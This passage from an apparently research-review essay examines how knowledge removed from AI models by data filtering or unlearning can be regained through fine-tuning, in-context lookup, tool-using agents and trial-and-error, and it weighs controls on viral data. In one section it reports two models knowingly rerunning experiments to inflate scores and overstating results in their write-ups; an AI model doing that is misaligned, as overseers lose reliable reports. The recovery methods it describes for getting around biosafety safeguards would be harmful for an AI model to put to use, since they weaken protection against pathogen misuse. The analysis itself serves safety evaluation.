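Maiwald and colleagues ran a related test on their protein models. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77% of the damage that filtering did to the largest model's predictions of viral proteins, but for only 12,703 (3%) of the 434,907 viral sequences used for retraining. When the researchers repeated the retraining without retroviruses, the models recovered on the other viral families at about the same cost as before.

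So an attacker interested in the other virus families would not need the retrovirus data. For controlling data, it matters more whether the models stayed poor at retroviruses, but Maiwald and colleagues do not report that result separately.

Their evidence that a model needs data from the target family comes from pretraining instead. The narrowest filter removed only the virus families that infect people and left about 379,000 other viral sequences in the training data. The 650-million-weight model trained on this data was worse mainly on the missing families, and training on the other viruses had not made up for them. This filter removed 0.11% of all sequences, yet it did almost two-thirds as much damage to viral predictions as the broadest filter, which removed 4.8%.

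In another, less reassuring experiment, the researchers trained a filtered model with 3 billion weights on laboratory measurements of how mutations affect non-viral proteins. Its predictions for viral proteins also improved. Their average correlation with laboratory results rose from 0.14 to 0.21, which closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, and the filtered model closed only about 22% of the gap to that improved version.

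Someone who wants a model as good as the original unfiltered one can get more than half of the way there without any viral data, but 22% is the better estimate of how much of the filter's effect the training undid. Adding 13 sets of viral measurements to the 122 non-viral sets raised the two figures to 82% and 46%, so even a small amount of data on the target made a large difference.

In the biological studies, recovery takes few resources when the sequences are public, as most of those for protein models are. Distant relatives seem to be a poor substitute for unavailable sequences in at least some tasks. Controlling the data could therefore be a stronger barrier than filtering it out of one model, if the data is not already public.

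### Restricting new pathogen data

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose such controls for newly created data. They sort biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0, which contains the vast majority of the data, would stay unrestricted. Level 1 covers the sequences and structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes. The higher levels mostly cover measurements that connect a virus's genes to its behaviour, such as how easily it spreads. Level 4 is for variants more dangerous than the known natural ones.

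The controls get stricter with each level. Level 1 data would come with managed access, download limits and records of who used it. At levels 3 and 4, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computing system to which they send their code. The data would stay inside, and only checked results would leave. Researchers could not remove the raw weights of models trained on the most hazardous data, since the weights can retain much of what the model learned.

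People outside such a system can't retrain an open model on the measurements if they can't get them. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that this would make it safer to publish model weights and reduce the need for complicated safeguards inside the models. More than 100 researchers had endorsed the general idea of data controls after a 2025 conference, though not necessarily this version.

The most obvious objection is that restrictions come too late for data that is already online. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out that other people can still retrain a model on whatever remains on the web. The new proposal would do little about ordinary viral sequences, which are mostly public. Scientists have long argued about open access to such data, and the National Academies' *Seeking Security* (2004) describes a 2003 workshop on whether to restrict access to pathogen genomes.

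Restricting access has a better chance of working for measurements of what genetic sequences do. Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* (2026) cites a National Academies report that found a lack of high-quality data linking traits such as virulence to genetic sequences. Much of the most sensitive data may therefore not exist yet, so whoever creates it could still decide who gets it.

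The levels also rest on the assumption that a model needs measurements of a trait to learn to predict it, which could turn out to be false. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses replicate and survive, and that the levels would need revising if models can generalise that far. The influenza probe raises a different problem, because if 37 labelled strains are enough for a rough prediction, even a small leak could undermine the controls.

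Restrictions could also slow the response to an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this concern about the first months of the pandemic. The proposal would lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That exception is sensible, but officials would have to apply it within days, when they may not yet know how serious the outbreak is.

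Routine research would face delays as well. Bloomfield and colleagues want guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal, noting that existing committees for human genetic data can take months to answer a request. They also ask for public funding, because secure systems with enough computing power for AI training would be expensive. They concede that the scheme can work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules, since data published by one country would be available everywhere.

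### What a count of examples leaves out

Sample counts leave out the work of getting a usable dataset. Maiwald and colleagues also exclude the cost of finding and preparing the data, which is reasonable for public protein sequences, but that cost matters more for text. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on a collection that the makers of WMDP had already assembled and shared with registered users. Someone starting from nothing would have to work out which papers matter, obtain them and remove the irrelevant ones, and a person who lacks the knowledge would struggle to judge which papers contain it.

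GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* lists help with removing safeguards from open biological models as one way language models could add to biosecurity risk. An agent that can search, write code and clean data reduces the work of preparing the examples, though not the number needed, so a 2025 figure for the skilled labour involved may already be too high.

A language model might also write the examples. This is easy when the target is an unlearned model, since the text only has to help it recover what it learned before, and some of the text that worked for Hu and colleagues came from a language model. For a filtered model, the examples have to supply the missing material, so they must come from a model that has learned it and won't refuse to write it. An unfiltered open model with its refusals removed could meet both conditions. The difficulty of getting examples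 would then depend on the least protected model that has learned the subject, although anyone who had that model could often just use it directly.

Laboratory measurements are harder to replace. A model can invent a plausible table of results, but the table contains no more information about the virus than the model already had. If existing models cannot predict a trait, someone still has to run the experiments.

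## Looking removed knowledge up instead of relearning it

A model can use a text without being trained on it. It computes each new token from its weights and its context, which consists of the question, any attached documents and the conversation so far. Pasting a virology paper into the context changes the model's activations but not its weights. The model can then answer questions about the paper, but once the paper is removed from the context, the model answers as it did before.

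This takes very little compute. Reading a token costs about two FLOPs per weight, compared with six for training on it. For a model the size of those O'Brien and colleagues trained, reading a 500-token abstract takes

2 × 6.9 billion × 500 ≈ 7 trillion FLOPs

A user has to supply the abstract again in every new conversation, but the model would have to read it almost two million times to use as much compute as one of the longest fine-tuning runs. If giving the model a text counts as relearning, then restoring a fact takes almost no compute, whatever the developer did to the weights, though the user still has to find the right text.

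### Why perfect unlearning would not be enough

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that unlearning therefore cannot control by itself what a model will produce. They have no quarrel with unlearning for privacy. Their target is the hope that a model without some piece of knowledge cannot serve the purpose that needs it. If M is the original model, M̂ the unlearned one and x a question about the removed subject, they expect a user to be able to find a prompt for which

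M̂(prompt + x) ≈ M(x)

They illustrate this with a model that has learned a few basic features of animals and builds concepts from them. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail. A tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. Suppose the developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly. The model still has the concepts "cat", "big" and "striped", which are used for other animals, so a user can define a tiger in one sentence and the model can reason about tigers again. Removing the features as well would damage the model's knowledge of zebras. Better unlearning can't help, because at best it produces a model that never learned about tigers.

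The paper reports no experiments, and the argument depends on how much information the user has to supply. One sentence restores the concept of a tiger because the model still has the other concepts the sentence uses. A concept that depends on dozens of other missing concepts would need a much longer prompt, written by someone who already understands it or has found a text that explains it.

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs. They expect such filters to be imperfect, because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context, and users can split a harmful request into harmless pieces. A malicious user can even learn from a refusal which recipe is worth pursuing. Filters also require control over the running model, which the developer of an open-weight model doesn't have.

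### An exam with the book open

O'Brien and colleagues tested the argument on their filtered models. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from the collection of biology papers. The questions were supposed to be ones that experts could answer without the abstract and that non-experts would find hard without it but trivial with it. The filtered models received only the question in the closed-book version, and both the question and the abstract in the open-book version.

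The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract. Those that had also undergone circuit breaking often failed to give the right answer even when the abstract contained it, because scrambling the activations on hazardous text interferes with reading as well as recall. Filtering and circuit breaking protect against different attacks, but someone who has the weights can combine those attacks. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models and then gave them the abstracts, none of the defences held.

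The questions were deliberately easy, so the test shows only that a filtered model can pick a fact out of a short passage, not that it could find the passage or do anything difficult with it. O'Brien and colleagues also see a use for this ability in hosted models. A provider could keep sensitive material in a database and open it only to trusted users, while everyone else used the model without it. The provider could switch that access on or off without retraining the model.

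Other safeguards applied after training can also impair a model's ability to use information in its prompt. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) used six unlearning methods to make two small models forget fictional authors from TOFU. They then asked the models about those authors with the answer in the prompt. On one model, three of the methods, including RMU, cut performance to nearly zero. In one example from the paper, the RMU model was given the answer but replied with one repeated syllable.

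Peng and colleagues regard this as a defect because they have in mind harmless material, such as a customer's own records. They corrected it with an extra training term that rewards the unlearned model for answering as the original would when the fact is in the prompt. With RMU, scores for answering from the prompt rose from below 0.05 to 0.99 and 0.97 out of 1 on the two models, while recall without the fact in the prompt barely changed. The defect is welcome when the knowledge is dangerous, but it works by blocking the model from using what it reads, and the fine-tuning result suggests that such blocks are easy to remove.

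### Two studies of agents, with opposite results

An agent with search tools can look for removed knowledge itself, without being handed the relevant page. In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) made small open models forget facts about famous people or the Harry Potter books, then gave them web search, a page reader and a local database of documents on the same subjects. They scored answers by the share of the reference answer's words that appeared in the right order. The table shows results for negative preference optimization (NPO), a method that trains a model to assign the forgotten answers a lower probability than it did before.

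| Model and subject | Original, no tools | Unlearned, no tools | Original, with tools | Unlearned, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B, famous people | 57.7 | 44.6 | 74.6 | 68.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, famous people | 49.3 | 35.1 | 67.6 | 61.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B, famous people | 58.2 | 28.3 | 86.7 | 86.0 |
| Qwen-3-4B, Harry Potter | 37.9 | 9.7 | 43.3 | 29.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Harry Potter | 17.7 | 10.0 | 34.9 | 32.9 |

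Tools also raise the original model's score, so the fairest way to measure what unlearning still achieves is to compare the original and unlearned models when both have tools. In every row, tools shrank the gap between them by more than half. For Qwen-3-8B, it fell from about 30 points to less than one.

Chen and colleagues checked whether the agent software itself was responsible for the higher score. Running the unlearned Qwen-3-4B as an agent with the tools switched off added 1.2 points, and switching them on added another 22.8. The model used a tool on only 76.6% of the questions about famous people. Adding an instruction to search before answering raised that to 100% and the score from 68.6 to 89.9.

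They then trained the unlearned model not to look up the forgotten facts, penalising it for searching for them and for revealing the answers. The score with tools fell from 68.6 to 47.5, close to the level without tools, but the instruction to search first raised it again to 59.6. The attackers in these tests could change the prompt and the tools but did not retrain the model. Retraining would probably make the model search for the facts again, given how other safeguards of this kind have fared.

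Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, got the opposite result from search. They applied three unlearning methods, including NPO, to two models with 8 billion weights each, aiming to remove ten of TOFU's 200 invented authors. One version of each agent could search an offline collection of author profiles. Another had a persistent memory, which stored notes, and software automatically added the most relevant notes to the prompt. The score was again based on shared words but also penalised superfluous ones.

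Search lowered the average score on the forgotten authors from 29.7 to 12.9. Memory raised it to 33.7, and scores rose in five of the six combinations of model and method. From the search result alone, a reader might conclude that web search helps a model forget.

The scores on the other 190 authors rule that out. Search cut them from 34.9 to 17.3, and a working search tool should not halve a model's score on things it is supposed to know. With the search tool, one of the two models, Qwen3-8B, returned an empty answer to between 24.5% and 58% of the questions about forgotten authors. The other, Llama-3.1-8B, almost always answered, but badly. In a printed example, Qwen3-8B was asked about one author and gave an answer about another. Lin and colleagues caution that the low scores on retained authors limit what the search results can show about recovery.

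Memory was easier for the models to use than search. The notes were already in the prompt, whereas search required the agent to issue a valid request, get the right profile and use what came back. Unlearning may have damaged those skills. Lin and colleagues adjusted all the weights by default, while Chen and colleagues, in their tests on famous people, trained only small add-ons to part of each layer. However, Lin and colleagues did not run the original models with search, so the cause could equally be a poorly suited search tool. Chen and colleagues did run that comparison, and the tools clearly worked there.

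The scoring may have widened the difference. TOFU's reference answers are whole sentences, so a correct answer scores poorly if it is only three words long or is inside a long paragraph. Many of the answers about famous people are just a name or a place, and the score Chen and colleagues used does not penalise extra words.

It is also unclear whether the forgotten answers were available to look up. Lin and colleagues describe a collection built from all 200 authors, but they write in the caption of their overview figure that neither the memory nor the profiles contained the forgotten ones. Their absence would explain why memory added 22 points on the retained authors and only four on the forgotten ones, but so would the impaired reading that Peng and colleagues found on the same dataset and one of the same models. Until this is settled, the study is good evidence that unlearning and tools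 can interact badly in small models, but weak evidence about how much an agent can recover. Chen and colleagues' results are a better guide to recovery, at least for facts that are easy to find.

### Units for the cost of a lookup

Training steps and GPU-hours don't suit this route. The natural units are the searches an agent makes, the pages it opens, the tokens it reads and the share of attempts that succeed. Since failed attempts also cost something,

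cost per correct answer = cost per attempt / share of attempts that succeed

Suppose an agent makes three searches and reads five pages of 2,000 tokens each per attempt, and succeeds 60% of the time. A correct answer then takes on average five searches, about eight pages and roughly 17,000 tokens. The formula assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first and that the user can recognise a correct answer, since otherwise trying again helps little.

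Neither agent study reports enough to fill in the formula. Both give the share of questions on which the agent used a tool, and Lin and colleagues also report the shares of empty answers and refusals. Neither counts searches, pages or tokens per question, and both report average word overlap instead of the share of answers that were correct. O'Brien and colleagues supplied the abstract, so their test leaves out the work of searching. An agent's software can log searches, pages and tokens automatically, so reporting them would take little extra work.

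An agent without a memory also incurs the cost of lookup again each time, whereas fine-tuning is a one-time cost, however many questions the model then answers. An agent with persistent memory can save what it finds and look it up later at lower cost, still without any change to the weights.

### Where lookup fails

An agent can't look up what nobody has published. Restrictions on new pathogen data would therefore hinder searching as well as retraining.

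A subject may also be too large for a model to read when it needs the information. The biology papers that O'Brien and colleagues used for fine-tuning come to about 150 million tokens, so a context of one million tokens would hold less than 1% of them. Search gets around this by retrieving only the relevant pages, but a model with no knowledge of a field may not produce the right queries.

Models can struggle to use information even when everything they need fits in the context. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,899 expert-written tasks that depend on new material, such as the laws of a fictional country or the manual of an unfamiliar product. The material and task together averaged 10,400 tokens and never exceeded 65,000. Without the material, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With it, the best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Tasks that required working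 out a pattern from data or simulating a system were harder, and the models solved an average of 11.8% of them.

That figure makes the models look worse at absorbing facts than they were, because a task counted as solved only if the answer met every item on a checklist of about 17. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual items. In three quarters of the answers that failed on a single item, the model had broken a rule stated in the material, such as a required check or label, rather than missed a fact. Twelve methods for retrieving, reorganising or checking the material barely helped, but having the model list the rules before answering raised the share of solved tasks to 28%. OpenAI has released much stronger models since GPT-5.1, so the best score now is probably higher. Overlooking a rule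 still matters for dangerous knowledge, because a procedure may not work if one condition is missed.

Practical skill is harder to convey in text. *BenchBench-Protocol* (August 2026) tests whether models can reason about laboratory protocols and modify them. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available credit, and the other models earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. Claude Opus 5 would have earned about 75% if the user could always pick the best of ten answers to each task. The models lost this credit on written planning alone, without having to do any lab work. Experienced scientists learn some of what they know by doing experiments, and an agent would have to run its own to learn it.

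### When a person could do the search

O'Brien and colleagues point out that if an agent can find harmful information with a search tool, a person can use the same tool, so the model adds little. This objection is right for most of the questions in these studies. For example, anyone can look up where Stephen King was born faster than they can set up an agent to do it.

The argument is less convincing when finding the text is only a small part of the work. A novice may not know the technical terms to search for, or may find the right paper and not understand it. An agent can translate a vague question into those terms, read fifty papers in an afternoon, notice that two of them disagree, and explain the result in plain language. It can also look something up halfway through a long task, when the person would not have realised anything was missing.

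These are also the tasks where removal could still slow an agent down, because a model that lacks the background may choose worse searches and overlook what matters in the results. To measure this, researchers would need to give a filtered and an unfiltered model the same tools and long task, then compare how many searches and tokens each one needs to finish. Chen and colleagues came closest to this test, but most of their questions had short answers that one or two searches could find.

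## Counting the interactions an agent needs to learn by trial

A model that cannot train on the missing material or find it by searching may still work it out by trying something, looking at the result and trying again. Each action it takes, such as running a program or starting an experiment, counts as one interaction step together with the response. Interaction cost follows the pattern of the other relearning costs:

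I(M, E) = the smallest expected number of interaction steps in environment E after which agent M scores at least τ

M covers both the model and the software that runs it, because the software determines what the agent remembers between steps. The definition includes E because environments differ in how quickly and precisely they reveal errors. A compiler can point to the faulty line of a program within a second, while a crop failure can take a season to discover and doesn't show which of twenty conditions was wrong.

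### Steps, episodes, experiments and days

Suppose an agent is trying to rediscover a lost bread recipe. Each action, such as weighing the flour or setting the oven, is a step. Each complete attempt at a loaf, ending in success or failure, is an episode. If the agent simulates most of its attempts on a computer, only the loaves it actually bakes are real-world experiments that use up flour.

Elapsed time is separate from the number of interactions. With ten ovens the agent can bake ten loaves in a day, but it learns less than it would by baking one loaf a day for ten days, because it can't use the first result to choose the second recipe. In *TasteVal*, a test of how well models design experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) similarly note that a longer computing run allows more rounds of learning, whereas a bigger cluster only allows more experiments per round.

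An agent can also run out of one resource while it has plenty of another. Research & Development World describes a research agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol that spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, when it still had about 100 hours left to work.

### From success rate to number of attempts

Let p be the probability that an episode succeeds, and suppose the agent learns nothing from a failure. It always uses one episode, and with probability 1 − p it is then back where it started. The expected number of episodes n therefore satisfies

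n = 1 + (1 − p) × n, which gives n = 1/p

An agent that succeeds in 1% of episodes needs 100 episodes on average to get its first success, and one that succeeds in 0.01% needs 10,000. The actual number varies widely. If the success rate is p, the agent still has about a 37% chance of no successes after 1/p episodes, and it needs about 3/p episodes for a 95% chance of at least one.

The number of episodes means little without their length. Ten thousand one-second episodes take less than three hours. Ten thousand week-long episodes would take 192 years, or almost two years with a hundred sets of equipment running at once.

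Agents usually learn something from failure, which reduces the number of tries they need. If there are 10,000 equally likely settings and only one works, an agent that guesses afresh each time needs 10,000 tries on average. One that keeps a list of its failures needs about 5,000. If each failure also reveals whether the setting was too high or too low, 14 tries are always enough. So removing the agent's prior knowledge of the setting might add thousands of tries or hardly any, depending on what the environment reveals.

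As with repeated lookups, the agent also has to recognise success, which is harder when a lucky measurement can look like a working result.

### Reinforcement learning needs successes to reinforce

One success solves the problem once. To make a model succeed reliably, developers often use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. In a common version, the model makes a group of G attempts at the same problem, and training favours the attempts that did better than the group's average. If all of them fail, none is better than average and the group teaches nothing. The chance that a group contains at least one success is

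1 − (1 − p)^G

With p = 0.01, a group of 16 attempts has about a 15% chance of being useful, so it takes about 7 groups on average to get the first useful one. With p = 0.0001, the chance is 0.16%, and it takes about 625 groups, or 10,000 attempts.

A single useful group is rarely enough. To measure how many a model needs, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text games, so they controlled what the models had seen before. In most games a familiar tool removes an obstacle, such as a key that opens a chest, though it fails a fifth of the time by chance. In a few games the rule has changed and only a second tool, such as a hammer, works. For the reliable rules in this experiment, the hammer becomes the better choice after two failures with the key.

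The researchers varied how often the training games showed a switch at that point, from 1 in 23 decisions to 1 in 23,000. This is a little like data filtering, because keys and hammers stay in the text and only the useful behaviour becomes rare. Each model then had 102,400 attempts during reinforcement learning and was rewarded only for leaving the room in time.

When the switch appeared in 1 of 23 decisions in the training games, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned it. When it appeared in 1 of 232 decisions or less often, none of 90 runs did. In those runs, reinforcement learning cut the model's already small probability of switching by between a quarter and a half, because the key still worked most of the time and training kept rewarding its use.

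Nearly every run was all or nothing. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch on none of nine test rules, 53 learned it on all nine, and only 19 ended up in between. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict the odds before training by adding up, over all the groups in a run, the chance that the group would contain a winning switch:

D = sum over all groups of 1 − (1 − q)^G

Here q is the untrained model's chance of switching at the right moment and winning, which varies from problem to problem. About one run in ten learned to switch at D = 10, about half at D = 35, and about nine in ten at D = 80. If the same threshold applied to the earlier example, a run would need about 240 groups at p = 0.01, and 22,000 at p = 0.0001, for an even chance of success.

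The threshold of 35 is specific to this world and training recipe. A lower learning rate, for instance, raised it two- to three-fold. The models had at most 85 million weights, and the researchers tried only one family of reinforcement learning methods. But across twelve changes of recipe, the number of successful groups predicted the outcome better than the number of attempts did. Dividing the same attempts into groups of 256 instead of 4 or 16 cut the share of successful runs from 9 in 10 to 1 in 10, because a second success in the same group adds little.

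A small budget could easily mislead a developer who tests a filtered model this way. At 1 in 232, 15 of 20 runs learned the capability with four to eight times the original budget, almost exactly the number predicted from the count. On the original budget, it had seemed out of reach and getting further away. By the same calculation, a switch ten times rarer would need about 40 times the original budget for even odds of success. Restarting from scratch also hides what a model can learn. One long run succeeded for 9 of 10 models, but eight fresh starts sharing the same total budget produced any success for only 3 of 10.

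In one run, the model never tried the hammer on one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching tools on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. Successes on the other rules had been enough to teach it a general habit of trying the other tool. If larger models behave similarly, reinforcement learning on harmless tasks could restore a removed skill that has the same structure.

### What feedback on partial progress does

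Many tasks have several steps that must all be right. Suppose a procedure has four hidden steps and the agent guesses each one correctly with probability 0.1. If the agent learns only whether the whole procedure worked, an episode succeeds with probability 0.1⁴, and the first success takes 10,000 episodes on average. If it gets a signal as soon as each step is right, it can find the first step in about 10 episodes, keep it, and move on to the second, so it needs about 40 episodes in total.

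The table shows the average number of episodes for an agent that already knows some of the four steps.

| Steps the agent has to guess | Feedback only at the end | Feedback on each step in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 20 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 30 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 40 |

Each further step that a developer removes multiplies the number of episodes needed by ten if feedback comes only at the end, but adds just ten episodes if feedback comes on each step. If the agent could see after every episode which of the four guesses were right, it could work on all four at once and would need only about 20 episodes.

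Removal therefore protects most where feedback is sparse, slow or expensive. It protects less in software, because programs run in seconds, cost almost nothing to rerun and often produce error messages that show what went wrong. It protects more in biology, where an experiment may take weeks and use up scarce materials, and a failure may have many possible causes. Even in biology, the protection depends on the whole environment. A good simulator, or an inexpensive measurement halfway through a procedure, could move a task from the middle column of the table towards the right-hand one.

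### Rediscovering a result the model never saw

The formulas describe an agent that guesses, but capable models also reason from what they know. In *Unlearning as Ablation*, Yang (2025) proposes testing how well models can reason their way back to missing knowledge, to find out whether they can produce new science or only recombine what they memorised. A tester would choose a known result, such as a theorem, and make the model unlearn it together with its "forget-closure", which includes paraphrases, supporting lemmas and chains of reasoning that lead to it. The model would then have to derive the result again from permitted axioms and tools.

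The suggested pilots use subjects in which a computer can check the answer. In mathematics, a proof assistant would accept or reject the new proof. In computing, the model would forget the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, a fast way to find one string of text inside another, and then have to write an efficient replacement that passes hidden tests. Yang would report the share of trials that succeed, along with checks for leaked knowledge and damage to other abilities. The paper is a proposal and reports no experiments.

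The share of successful trials would estimate p, so the design is already a first step toward estimating how many interactions an agent needs. It has two weaknesses for this purpose. First, current unlearning methods often leave the knowledge in the weights, and a model that recalls a lemma it was supposed to forget would look like one that had discovered it. Yang plans audits to catch this, including attempts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. The second weakness, the boundary of the forget-closure, is harder to resolve. Every theorem follows from the axioms, so the tester has to choose where to stop removing knowledge, and the number of steps needed to rederive the theorem depends on that choice. A tester removing a dangerous capability would likewise have to choose how much ordinary science to leave in.

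Testing a model on a result published after its training data ends avoids the first weakness. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test by the research group Epoch AI. It used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the paper that introduced SDPO, to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

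GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain after adjustment for how much it slowed training, or 35% on a more generous reading. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, according to Owen and Bye. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their reasoning indicated that they knew this would inflate the results. Both overstated their findings in their write-ups.

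Thousands of dollars' worth of experiments therefore did not make up for one missing paper. But the study covers only one technique and two models, and those models lacked more than knowledge of the technique. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably trained on the paper and still didn't fully match its result. Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the text. Some of the shortfall would therefore remain no matter what a developer left in the training data.

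SDPO also differs from knowledge that a developer has removed. The technique was missing from all the data available when the models were trained, whereas a filtered subject has usually left traces, such as neighbouring results, standard tools and passing mentions that the filter missed. An agent might therefore recover a filtered subject more easily than it could invent something new. Both runs ended before full recovery, so they give only a lower limit on the number of interactions those two models would need. A score of 15% doesn't mean that the agent had taken 15% of the necessary steps, since the last part of a discovery may take much more or much less work than the first.

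### How quickly agents are improving at experiments

An agent that chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. Jaffe and Sherburn measured this skill on eight unpublished AI research tasks, such as selecting pretraining data and fine-tuning models. The model under test chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. The coding agent was the same in every run. Each run had 40 hours on one H100 chip and up to 120 hours of elapsed time. At least two of 24 recruited experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best attempt served as the standard for comparison.

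compute multiplier = compute the expert needed for a given score / compute the model needed for the same score

A model that takes 10 hours to reach a result that took the expert 20 hours has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If the three-month doubling continued for a year, the experimental compute needed for a given result would fall 16-fold, though the confidence interval on the doubling time gives a range of about 5-fold to 130-fold.

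Agents now reach a given point much sooner, but the quality of their final results has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of speeding up. The researchers classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found no component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions had none either, so this may reflect what the tasks called for rather than a limit on what agents can work out for themselves.

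An agent can run fewer experiments if it can predict their outcomes. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier runs. The best models' error was about halfway between that of a naive guess and the lowest that random variation allows. A model without background knowledge of a subject would presumably predict worse and have to run more experiments. Removing that knowledge might therefore increase the number of interactions an agent needs, even if its general research skill is unchanged.

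In another experiment, the researchers made feedback sparser by hiding the scoring function on four of the tasks, so the models no longer saw how well each attempt had done. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057, but with only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. In almost every run the models built their own test sets, and Opus 5.0 often used public data that resembled its guess about the hidden test. An agent can thus make some of its own feedback when the environment supplies little, so the 10,000-episode case in the table is less common than it looks.

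All these tasks had fast, clean scoring, which made them easier than most real research, and none involved physical experiments. Applying the three-month doubling time to laboratory biology would require evidence from that field. The doubling time is still a good reason to report the date and the model with any measured number of interactions.

### Counting actions against human play

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) provides a working example of a measure based on steps. It introduced a set of simple puzzle games that come without instructions or a stated goal. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo a move. The player has to learn everything else by trial, including what counts as winning. The games use no words or outside knowledge, and the designers tried to make them unlike existing games.

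An action is a move that goes to the game. Reasoning, tool calls and retries inside the agent don't count, however long they take. For each level, the score compares the agent's actions a with those of a human baseline h:

level score = (h / a)²

Ten members of the public played each game for the first time, and the baseline for a level is the performance of the player who ranked slightly above the middle of those who finished it. If that player took 10 actions and the agent took 100, the agent scores 1%. Extra credit for beating the baseline is limited. Later levels carry more weight than early ones, because a player may get through an early level by luck. On the first level of one game, random moves win 1 time in 355, so a player who learned nothing would need about 355 attempts. For most levels, the designers required random play to win less than 1 time in 10,000.

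Scores rose quickly in 2026. At the launch in March, the best model scored 0.5%. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives 7.78% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July on the same set of games. On September 3, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its earlier reasoning between requests. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% with software that preserved earlier reasoning.

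According to the launch-day figures, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that ARC Prize later revised five of its metrics.

The same weights could therefore appear as efficient as humans or far less so, depending on what the software let the model remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6. Zeng and colleagues went further by having models write each game's rules as a program and test it against everything that had happened so far. An old observation can then rule out a new idea without the agent taking another action to test it. This method brought scores on the easier public games to about 99% without changing the weights.

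More reasoning also reduced the number of actions. With the standard software, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort for $48,090, and 62.7% at maximum effort for $26,098. ARC Prize explains that the model solved games in fewer actions, which saved more money than the extra reasoning cost. A test that limits reasoning to save money could overstate both the number of interactions the model needs and the cost of running it.

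These games are a useful comparison for a filtered model because their rules are missing from every model's training data. Within about six months, agents went from failing almost completely to learning such rules as efficiently as people. However, the games respond immediately, without noise and at no cost, and removing knowledge protects least under those conditions.

Researchers would also need to change the scoring to measure recovery. A score of 25% could mean that the agent finished every level with twice as many actions as the human, or that it solved a quarter of the games at human pace and none of the rest. The first agent has the capability but needs more actions to use it, while the second mostly lacks it. The foundation also planned to stop an agent once it used five times the human median number of actions on a level. That makes sense for a leaderboard, since a slower agent would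 earn less than 4% anyway, but a weapon-maker might accept an agent that needed fifty times as many actions as a human. Researchers measuring recovery should publish the number of actions and let unsuccessful runs continue much longer.

### An experiment on removed knowledge

None of the studies described so far counts the interaction steps an agent needs to regain a capability that a developer deliberately removed. The reinforcement learning study made a behaviour rare in a toy world, Epoch AI used a technique that was new to the models, and the ARC-AGI-3 games were new to everyone. A direct measurement would need a model whose knowledge of a subject had been removed, an environment that responds to its attempts, and a second model that retains the knowledge for comparison.

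Lisp, the programming language that Roland and colleagues removed from one of their models, would be a convenient harmless subject. The experiment could run as follows:

1. Train two otherwise identical models, one with text about Lisp and one without. Make a third by unlearning Lisp in a copy of the first.
2. Give each model a program that runs Lisp code, but no manual, examples or web access.
3. Count every run of a program as one interaction step, and record when the agent can solve 80% of a set of hidden tasks.
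4. Repeat the test with full error messages, with only a verdict on the whole program, and with results that arrive in batches.
5. Repeat it with an invented language that none of the models has seen, to check whether filtering or unlearning damaged the ability to learn in general.

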